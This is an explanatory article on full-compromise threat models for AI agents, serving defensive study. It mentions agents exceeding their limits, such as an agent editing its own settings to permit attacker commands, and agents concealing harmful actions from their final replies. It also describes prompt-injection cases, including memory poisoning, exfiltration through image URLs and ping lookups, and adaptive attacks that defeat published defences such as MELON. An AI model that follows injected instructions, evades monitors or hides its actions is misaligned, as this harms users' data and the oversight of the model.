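# Threat models that assume full compromise of components in AI system security

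## What it means to assume that a component is fully compromised

In a full-compromise threat model, the analyst assumes that an attacker already controls one part of a computer system and works out how much harm the attacker could do from there. The analysis does not cover how the attacker got in or how likely that was. Security engineers have reasoned this way about shared computers and communication networks since the 1970s and 1980s. They now apply the method to AI systems, chiefly to the language model that drives an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a mail account) and to the server that holds a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). If the analysis succeeds, it gives a risk bound, which is a proven upper limit on the harm or leakage that any behaviour of the compromised part can cause under stated assumptions.

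### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, used to judge a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls these the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is for researchers who defend image classifiers and similar systems against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the system give a wrong answer. Other researchers had soon broken most of the defences published in that field.

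A defence claim without a threat model, they argue, is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. Suppose a company announces that its classifier is "robust". If the company can dismiss every successful attack as a kind it never meant, no experiment can refute the claim. If it meant every kind, a critic can easily refute it by painting over the picture until it shows something else. If the company instead claims that the classifier withstands any change below a certain size, even when the attacker knows its parameters, a single counterexample refutes the claim. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may be worth knowing about, but it does not break the defence.

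For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues give a common way of writing the claim down:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. The attacker can replace $x$ with any $x'$ whose distance $\mathcal{D}$ from the original is less than $\epsilon$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The maximum represents the attacker's choice of $x'$, and the expression is meaningful only because $\epsilon$ limits that choice. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the weights or plant a backdoor, which no defence against altered pictures could withstand. Every threat model, including one that assumes full compromise, must therefore limit the attacker in some way.

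### The parts of a system

A mail assistant built on a language model might read the user's incoming messages, many of them from strangers, store the user's account number, and fetch web pages. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, an ordinary program combines the request, the messages and the account number into one text and passes it to the model. The model returns text that contains the summary and may also contain a request to fetch a page, which the program passes to a fetching tool.

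A component is a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and permissions, such as the language model, the fetching tool or the server on which the model runs. An exposed interface is any channel through which a component receives data from the rest of the system or the outside, or sends data or requests to them. The model's obvious interfaces are its input and output text, but it can also have unintended ones, such as its running time if someone outside can measure it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes an attacker who infers a model's architecture from how long it takes to run.

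A prompt injection is an instruction placed in content that a language model reads, which the model may follow as if its user had given it. For example, a stranger might send the user a message containing an instruction to fetch a page from the stranger's site, with the user's account number added to the end of the address. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text, with no reliable marking of which part has authority. If the model produces the fetch request, the tool sends it, and the attacker can read the account number in their web server's log, even if the page doesn't exist. Security engineers call the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system exfiltration.

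Commercial products have had this flaw. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, describes eleven attacks on agents. In one, an injected instruction in a document or website reached the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text. In another, a prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a developer's machine and then run `ping`, a harmless-looking command that checks whether another computer answers. `ping` first has to look up the other computer's name, and that lookup carried the keys off the machine.

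The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on a part, not that anyone has found the part trustworthy. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor as trusted, and the model and most of its tools as untrusted.

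The reference monitor is the trusted part that allows or refuses each requested action according to a policy. The idea comes to us through *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force that set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run at every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson compared a commercial operating system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this memory protection switched off. The system also had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine.

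Complete mediation requires every security-relevant action to pass through the reference monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extend this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people tend to forget it. They also advise being suspicious of any system that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. In the mail assistant, the monitor would sit between the model and the fetching tool and inspect each address. If the window that displays the assistant's replies also loads any pictures in them without going through the monitor, the attacker can bypass the monitor, because loading a picture sends a web request.

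Checking addresses for the account number can fail because the model could write the digits as letters. Information flow control deals with this by labelling data according to its origin and sensitivity and restricting where it may go. The account number gets a "secret" label, anything the model writes after reading it inherits the label, and nothing with that label may go to an outside site, whatever form it takes.

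A monitor can enforce its policy perfectly and still let data out. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its rules allowed `ping` without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy expresses what the user wanted.

### Knowledge, inputs and behaviour

A component is fully compromised when an attacker controls what it does. Knowing everything about the component or controlling its inputs is not enough. When people say that an attacker "has" or "controls" a model, they may mean any of these three things.

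In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters but does not necessarily control the model. If the mail assistant runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, the stranger can try thousands of wordings at home and send the one that works best. But the stranger still has to get the message read, and the model still computes its own output from it. An attacker may also know the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. Carlini and colleagues regard tests that use only non-adaptive attacks as of very little value. They add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against one who doesn't know the parameters, but not the reverse.

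Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel have useful terms for the degrees of control an attacker can have over an input. An attacker who can "make arbitrary changes" to something can rewrite all of it. One who can "contribute" can add to it but can't read the rest. One who can "influence" it affects it only indirectly. Under their rule, control over a part usually gives weaker control over the whole, and control over an input usually gives weaker control over the output. The stranger who writes to the mail assistant has complete control of one message. The model reads that message alongside a user's request that the stranger has never seen, so the stranger can only contribute to the input as a whole and influence the output. Even a customer who writes the model's entire input can only influence the output.

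Full compromise is the assumption that the attacker chooses everything a component does, within what its interfaces physically allow. In the mail assistant, the analyst treats the language model as if the attacker had replaced it. The attacker reads all the text that the program passes in and writes all the text that comes out. The analysis therefore doesn't depend on how persuasive the stranger's message was or how well the model was trained.

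The attacker in that seat is still confined. They cannot fetch a page; they can write a request for one, which the monitor then allows or refuses. They cannot read messages that the program never passed to the model. If the program keeps the account number to itself, and enters it only on the bank's own payment form, they never see the number at all. Interfaces thus do the work that $\epsilon$ does for classifiers, by fixing the set of moves over which the analyst takes the maximum. Write $B$ for everything the component could do through its interfaces and $H(b)$ for the harm that follows from a behaviour $b$. A risk bound is then a proof that

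$$\max_{b \in B} H(b) \le h$$

for some stated limit $h$. If the analyst overlooks an interface (the timing of the model's replies, say), then $B$ is too small and the proof covers less than it seems to.

Assuming that a component is fully compromised rules out any guarantee about the quality of its own work. Nobody can prove that a fully compromised classifier labels pictures correctly, or that a fully compromised mail assistant writes an accurate summary, because the attacker controls the output. It is still possible to prove things about the rest of the system and what it allows to happen once it receives that output.

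A security bound that holds when the model is fully compromised also holds under prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the model could write any output that an injection can produce. The bound also covers a backdoor in the weights and a model that misbehaves without any attacker. The reverse does not follow, because a model's resistance to ten thousand injected messages does not show what would happen if the next one worked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its position on the broad coverage of the full-compromise assumption. It makes no assumption about how the model behaves and counts the model as a possible attacker of the monitor.

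When the compromised component is a server that holds model weights, the attacker's goal is to obtain the weights. The analyst assumes that the attacker can already read them on the server, and asks how much of them the attacker could send out through the server's communication channels.

### Where the assumption comes from

Generous assumptions about the attacker are much older than computers. In 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. He meant the secrecy of the tables, dictionaries and devices, not of the key, which correspondents can change. He reasoned that when many people carry such material into battle, any engagement may give it away, even without treason. Cryptographers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle, and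 it concerns only what the attacker knows. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to computers under the name "open design", and Carlini and colleagues applied it to machine learning.

A century after Kerckhoffs, *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) also gave the attacker control of a component's behaviour, but only the network's. The attacker can obtain any message in transit, alter or replay it, pose as someone else, and start conversations as a legitimate user. In a later account, *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, every message between honest parties passes through the attacker. Dolev and Yao still assume that nobody can break the encryption or tamper with the directory of public keys.

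An attacker with those powers can read a secret message without breaking any cipher. Suppose A wants to send B a secret text $M$. A encrypts it with B's public key, which gives $E_B(M)$, and sends it with both names attached. B decrypts it and, as a receipt, returns $M$ encrypted with the public key of whoever the message names as its sender. The saboteur Z intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with Z's own, and sends it on. B follows the protocol and returns $E_Z(M)$, which Z can read. A can prevent this by putting A's name inside the encrypted text, and Dolev and Yao prove the repaired protocol secure against anything the saboteur might do. They then show that adding a second layer of encryption, which looks like an improvement, lets Z read the message again. They conclude that informal arguments about security easily go wrong, and they offer a formal model with exact conditions for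 security. Much of the work described in later sections likewise gives the attacker full control of one part, assumes another part is sound, and proves something about the two together.

The practice of treating a component itself as hostile comes from operating systems. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the usual defence of keeping outsiders out was no help against somebody with a legitimate account. Anderson's panel therefore presumed that the user was malicious and could run their own programs, and complained that designers of commercial systems had dismissed that idea as unrealistic. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple mechanism that works under this presumption. A hardware register holds the lowest address that a program may use and the length of the range above it, and the hardware checks every memory reference against these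 two numbers. Only the supervisor, the trusted program that runs the machine, can change them, so a user's program cannot read another user's data, whatever code it contains.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating a language model in the same way as the hostile program. Anderson's scheme assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that locks and guards protect the machine, that its communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. The paper's approach also relies on some of these assumptions.

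Proponents of assuming full compromise of AI components argue that nobody can predict what an attacker will get a model to do, so limits are worth having only if they hold for everything the model could do. Critics reply that few real attackers have that much control, and that planning for them takes effort away from defending against more common attacks. Others would choose how strong an attacker to assume based on the value of the asset.

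## The case for assuming full compromise

Most researchers who want to secure agents have tried to make models harder to fool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that this reduces the number of successful attacks but argues that it cannot replace a reference monitor outside the model.

### Reasons to leave the model out of the guarantee

An engineer who wants to block attacks by recognising them has to know what they will look like. The mail assistant's attackers could write anything, in any language, and put it anywhere the assistant reads. OpenAI's post about protecting its Atlas browser lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages as places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, explains that filters and training do not fully solve the problem because they are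 attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who co-wrote *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, ran into the limits of relying on a model to recognize attacks when he found the `ping` flaw in Claude Code. In *Claude Code*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he recounts that Claude refused to contact well-known services that security testers use to catch leaked data, but sent the data when he switched to an unfamiliar domain.

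The requests a model can make are usually easier to describe than the texts that might provoke them. The mail assistant can only ask for actions that its tools offer, and the engineer chose the tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) acknowledges that the possible requests are harder to describe when agents combine tools as they go or can visit any address. Training gives weaker assurance because, according to the paper, a model trained never to do something obeys that rule only with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the context. An attacker chooses the inputs, so a probability that the developer measured on ordinary mail may be a poor guide to how the model handles hostile mail.

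A limit on what an assistant can do also works whatever causes the bad action. An assistant might pay €4,000 on a €400 invoice because a stranger told it to, because it misread the decimal point, or because it learned a goal in training that its user doesn't share. A €500 cap stops the payment in every case. Agents can do serious damage with no outside attacker directing them, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

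Companies also replace their models often, and susceptibility to attack varies widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that relied on the first figure would have to test again before switching to another model. A bound that makes no assumption about the model would still hold after the switch, unless the new model came with new interfaces, such as the ability to run code.

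### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences of language models, tailoring their method to each. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences aim to stop prompt injection, and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful material out of the model. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but researchers in this field usually test defences against a fixed set of old attack texts or a generic attack program. Nasr and colleagues adopted a stricter standard from cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure only if no attacker within stated computing limits can break it.

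Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed texts, the defended system processed them, each text received a score for how close it came to working, and the attacker revised the best ones. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and a second model rated them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 tries at the target. In another, the attacking model's weights changed as it learned what worked. The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

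| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Every case tested |
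| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 95% |

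The rows are not strictly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure where they could. The classifier figures are for systems running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks on MELON show how attackers can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model asks for the same action in both runs, the action probably came from injected text, and MELON flags it. An attack that did not account for this mechanism succeeded 76% of the time. Once the attacking model had a description of MELON, it added a line telling any system that was only summarising the file to disregard the instructions. The second run then did not ask for the injected action, so MELON had no match to flag, and the success rate rose to 95%.

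Some models were harder to attack than others. The standard attack text in AgentDojo, the benchmark used for most of these tests, never worked on GPT-5 Mini. The adaptive search succeeded against that model in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the rate, but they did not test this. Their search also had access to the classifiers' confidence scores, which an outsider may not be able to see.

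Each successful attack in these experiments made the model carry out one task the attacker had chosen. That is less than full compromise, so the experiments support the assumption only indirectly. Injected text probably can't produce every output, but nobody can say which outputs it can't produce. An engineer who leaves an output out of the analysis because no test has produced it is assuming, as the designers of the twelve defences did, that attackers will do no better than the tests.

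Nasr and colleagues did not test agents that set their plan before the model reads any untrusted text, because the attack would necessarily have failed against these agents in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks. For each, it names the security principles that the attacked system violated and suggests a defence. One of these principles is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. The table lists nine of the attacks; the other two targeted ChatGPT's memory and Claude Code.

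| Target | What happened | Principles violated, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A text file carried a hidden script that stole the user's login token | Information flow, complete mediation |
| Command-line tools | The model's output contained control codes that the terminal carried out | Information flow, complete mediation |
| Computer-use agents | A web page got the agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal | Information flow, least privilege, "human weak link" (here, an agent that falls for tricks designed for people) |
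| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made Copilot hide private data in a link, which the user clicked | Information flow, least privilege, complete mediation |
| Cursor | An entry in a task tracker led the code editor to leak secrets | Information flow, least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Devin (exposed ports) | The agent put its whole file system on a public web server | Information flow, least privilege |
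| Devin (secret leaks) | The agent sent out secrets through its shell or browser | Information flow, least privilege |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Information flow |
| Amp | The agent edited its own settings to allow the attacker's commands | Information flow, tamper resistance |

The attack on ChatGPT's memory took more than a year to develop, according to Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on Embrace The Red. In April 2023 OpenAI received a report that ChatGPT could leak data through image URLs. That December it introduced `url_safe`, a check that tells the app whether a link or image is safe to show. But the check ran in the user's app, and only the web version had it, so the iOS app stayed vulnerable. The macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same gap.

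OpenAI then gave ChatGPT a long-term memory. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories in it, and OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration of the full attack, which combined the two flaws by planting a memory with instructions to leak data through pictures. ChatGPT consults its memories in every new conversation. In July the injected text stopped working, and Rehberger found a way around that too.

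OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 by blocking the pictures. Web pages could still write to the memory, and Embrace The Red warns that `url_safe` still lets some information through. The fix nevertheless supports the paper's position, because it blocked a route for data to leave and so did not depend on the wording of the injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, traces the fault in Claude Code to an overly broad list of approved commands, which is also outside the model.

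A table compiled after the event can show that the same few weaknesses recur in products from different companies, but not how common such attacks are. The cases were hand-picked, ten of the eleven come from Rehberger's own blog, and all are demonstrations by researchers. The table also doesn't include any product that followed the principles, so it can't show that such a product would have withstood attack and still been useful. Every row lists a failure of information flow, which is close to true by definition for an attack that steals data. Deciding which principles an attack violated also takes judgement. The paper's summary table and text are inconsistent about whether the ChatGPT memory attack violated least privilege, and about two of the principles in the Cursor case.

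The paper claims only that its principles could have prevented the attacks if implemented, and in several cases it says that nobody yet knows how to implement them. For ChatGPT Operator, it rejects asking the user to confirm every page visit, since users may lack both the patience and the expertise. It prefers sandboxing or information flow control, but describes building either for a language model as an open problem.

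### The maximum loss

A risk bound for an agent has to cover sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to serious harm. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point when it describes security as a property of an agent's behaviour over time. Write $S(P)$ for the set of all action sequences that the monitor permits under a policy $P$ before somebody stops the agent, and $L(s)$ for the loss that a sequence $s$ causes. The bound is the maximum loss:

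$$M(P) = \max_{s \in S(P)} L(s)$$

Insurers and risk managers more often use the expected loss, which weights each possible loss by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{s \in S(P)} \Pr(s)\, L(s)$$

In the simplest case, the expected loss is the probability of an attack times the loss it causes. The maximum loss does not depend on probabilities, so an analyst can calculate it without guessing how often attackers will try to compromise the model or how often they will succeed. Since the expected loss is a weighted average of possible losses, it cannot exceed the maximum, however poor the probability estimates are.

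Suppose the mail assistant gets a payment tool. (The figures here are invented.) The tool blocks any payment that would take the day's total above €500. The user checks the account on the bank's own website often enough to notice a wrong payment and switch off the tool within three days. For now, the loss includes only money that leaves through the tool.

The obvious answer is three times €500, but an attacker who controls the model can do better. They pay themselves €500 just before midnight on Monday, and the allowance starts afresh a minute later. They take another €500 on each of Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, finishing just before the three days are up. With a daily cap $C$ and a detection time of $T$ whole days, the maximum loss is

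$$M(P) = (T+1)\,C = 4 \times €500 = €2{,}000$$

If the cap applied to any 24-hour period instead of the calendar day, the maximum would fall to €1,500. If the tool limited each payment to €500 but not the day's total, the attacker could empty the account in payments of €500 or less.

To compare this with the expected loss, suppose an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year and a typical thief takes €800. The expected loss is €8 a year, which hardly seems worth preventing. If somebody publishes a better attack and the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss rises to €400 a year, but the maximum loss from a single incident is still €2,000.

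The calculation depends as much on the detection time as on the cap. If the user relied on emailed warnings from the bank, a compromised assistant could leave them out of its summaries, and the theft could continue for months. Attackers can already do something similar. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, participants succeeded 8,648 times in making an agent do something harmful while keeping any sign of it out of the final reply.

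If the assistant can also send email to anyone without asking, the payment cap is as strict as before, but the analyst has to count the harm that messages can do. The attacker could forward a confidential contract whose disclosure would cost the user €200,000, which brings the maximum to at least €202,000. They could also request a password reset for one of the user's other accounts and forward the link to themselves, or write to a colleague in the user's name and ask for an urgent transfer. The maximum now depends on everything in the mailbox and on whatever the user's contacts might be persuaded to do, so no one can put a useful figure on it.

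The engineer can restore a useful bound by letting the assistant send mail only to the user's own address. The user can then forward anything worth sending. An attacker could still write a false account number into a summary, and the user might pay it by hand, which the €2,000 limit on the payment tool wouldn't cover.

Restricting the address removes sequences from $S(P)$ and adds none, so the maximum loss cannot rise. In general, if $S(P') \subseteq S(P)$, then $M(P') \le M(P)$. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts it among the main advantages of explicit policies that a narrower set of permitted actions still excludes everything the old set excluded, provided that the policy's meaning and enforcement stay the same. Defences that act on the model's behaviour don't guarantee that adding a restriction won't make attacks more successful. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran,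 people attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same task succeeded in 28.8% of attempts without the Spotlighting defence and 43.7% with it. Participants varied in skill, so Spotlighting may not have caused the increase, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

### Whether robust models would be enough

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model should not be the only barrier to attackers, while conceding the common objections that models are becoming hard to fool and that outside controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides what it may do has to guess what its user meant. Its behaviour can also change from one run to the next, or when an attacker alters the input slightly. Adding a second model to check the first helps, but attackers can find inputs that get past both.

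The success rates in the 2026 competition bear this out, at least where attackers can keep trying. If each attempt on the best model had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 500 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 0.92$$

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones. But an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost.

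OpenAI would benefit if models could be made fully resistant to prompt injection, but Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", much like scams on the web. The NCSC similarly warns in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* that there may never be a reliable remedy, as there is for attacks that smuggle commands into databases through web forms. OpenAI also advises designing agents so that damage stays limited even when some attacks succeed. This advice stops short of assuming full compromise, and OpenAI still relies on several layers of safeguards.

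*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves room for better models, but favours letting the model interpret requests and make plans while a separate mechanism authorises each protected action. Somebody has to write the policy for that mechanism, which can be difficult. A €500 cap is easy to state, but a rule to pay only the invoices the user owes is hard to state because enforcing it requires knowing which invoices are genuine. Another language model could translate the user's wishes into rules, but the guarantee would then depend on a model again. The paper lists a verifiable translator as an unsolved research problem. Until someone builds one, the payment tool can guarantee that a thief takes no more than €2,000, but not that the user wanted any particular payment.

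## Agent designs whose guarantees hold whatever the model does

The €500 cap holds whatever the model does, but a stranger can still determine who gets the money by sending an email. Some newer designs also limit that influence by controlling which text reaches the part of the agent that chooses actions and which data may go into each action. They differ in how much of the model they assume the attacker controls, and none of them ensures that the model does its own work correctly.

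### One model that plans and one that reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never reads text that a stranger might have written. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them and carries out the privileged model's requests.

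Suppose the user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, then to get a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model to be summarized and stores the reply as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names and never reads the email or the summary.

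If the email contains an instruction to fetch a page with the account number in its address, the quarantined model may follow it, but the controller doesn't treat anything that model writes as a request. An analyst can therefore assume that the attacker controls the quarantined model completely, since none of its outputs can add a tool call. The analyst can't assume the same of the privileged model, which is safe only because of what it reads. A backdoor in its weights that the user's own words happened to trigger would defeat the pattern.

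Willison lets the quarantined model pass an answer to the privileged one only if the answer comes from a fixed list of categories. The controller can check that the answer is on the list, and a category name such as "invoice" can't carry an instruction. An attacker can still make the quarantined model choose the wrong category.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if even one later feature lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade the user to paste encoded private data into the attacker's website.

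Willison's pattern still lets an attacker change the details of an action. If the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in notes that a stranger can edit, the privileged model may request the right action with the wrong address. Willison later welcomed CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, partly because it fixes this flaw.

### CaMeL: a plan in code, with labels on the values

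CaMeL keeps the two models, but its privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the system and give a small plan for telling Bob about a meeting. In slightly simplified form it is:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", messages, EmailAddress)
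send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the first line, it calls the tool that reads the chat channel and stores the result with labels recording where the text came from and who may read it. On the second line, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which must return an answer in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the answer according to its inputs, so the address counts as coming from the channel.

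The interpreter runs the policy for the sending tool before it executes the third line. The policy is a small function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or refuse the call, with a reason.

Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel giving their own address as Bob's new one, and the quarantined model returns that address. The program is the same as before, and the words "Meeting at 3pm" are trusted because they come from the program. But the recipient comes from a channel that outsiders can write to. If the policy allows only recipients from trusted sources, the interpreter blocks the message. It would also block Bob's real address if that were read from the channel, because it would have the same label. A program that looked up Bob's address in the user's own contacts would be allowed to send the message.

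In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) use the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection of the plan. An agent has this property if its execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select a branch the plan already contains, but cannot add one. For example, if the plan forwards urgent messages to the user's manager, a stranger can get a message forwarded by making it look urgent.

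CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT adds a check on the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan, which is a program, into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. A model checker then tests every path through those states against rules, such as one that the agent never cuts a computer off from the network without the incident team's approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The rules can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent closes every ticket it opens, which a check on single calls can't express. To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

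*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types and does not inspect the final reply. A summary can therefore contain an instruction aimed at the person who reads it.

### FIDES: labels on what the model has read

Many agents don't write a plan first. The model asks for one tool call, reads the result and then decides what to do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that applies labels to this kind of agent. Its basic labels are the same ones that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls standard for integrity and confidentiality:

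$$\text{trusted} \sqsubseteq \text{untrusted}, \qquad \text{public} \sqsubseteq \text{secret}$$

Data that combines two inputs gets the more restrictive of their labels for both trust and confidentiality. A trusted request combined with an untrusted email is untrusted, and a public page combined with a secret number is secret. In a more detailed version, the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and combined data keeps only the names on both lists.

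In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once the model has read that email, its whole context (the text it is working from) becomes untrusted. A policy that allows email to outside addresses only when the context is trusted therefore blocks the email to the attacker.

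CaMeL checks the labels on a call's arguments. FIDES can also check the label on the context in which the model decided to make the call, because it has no fixed plan to ensure that the decision can be trusted.

An agent would be of little use if it lost its permissions after reading its first email. FIDES therefore hides a tool's result in a variable, much as Willison's controller does, whenever the result would make the context's label more restrictive. It leaves other results visible. Hiding is enough for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data independent, such as forwarding the latest message to a manager, where the same sequence of calls is right whatever the data contain. Completing today's tasks from a to-do list is not data independent, because the list determines which calls to make.

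For those tasks, the planner can ask a quarantined model a question, and the model must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer can carry very little of an injected instruction. FIDES labels each answer with its type, so a policy can treat a yes or no more leniently than a paragraph of text.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped every injection when it had suitable policies. With the policy checks switched off, practical attacks succeeded against every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text from the planner was not enough by itself.

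Costa and colleagues assume that the model and the user's messages are trusted and that the attacker tampers with what tools return. A model with a backdoor could request a harmful action before reading anything untrusted, and a check that its context is trustworthy would allow the request. A rule about secret data or a limit on the tool itself might still block it.

### Relative security

An engineer can enforce a policy on labels and still not know whether it releases the right things. A natural standard is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. Write $O_X(s,a)$ for what the attacker observes when agent $X$ runs with secrets $s$ and the attacker supplies content $a$. Noninterference requires, for all $s_1$, $s_2$ and $a$,

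$$O_X(s_1,a) = O_X(s_2,a)$$

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that noninterference is too strict for most useful agents. Consider an assistant that answers meeting requests with the times when its user is free. If an attacker asks for a meeting, the answer depends on the user's calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by answering. A policy could list what the assistant may release, but someone would have to write one for every task.

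An agent can be secure even when its model obeys an injected instruction. If an attacker writes "send your calendar" to the calendar assistant and the model complies, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed. Calling an agent insecure whenever its model obeys such an instruction would be simpler, but it would also misjudge this assistant.

Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is a leak that the reference agent already has. With $L$ for the real agent and $R$ for the reference, and leaving out some technical conditions, this means that for every pair of secrets

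$$\exists a:\; O_L(s_1,a) \neq O_L(s_2,a) \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists a':\; O_R(s_1,a') \neq O_R(s_2,a')$$

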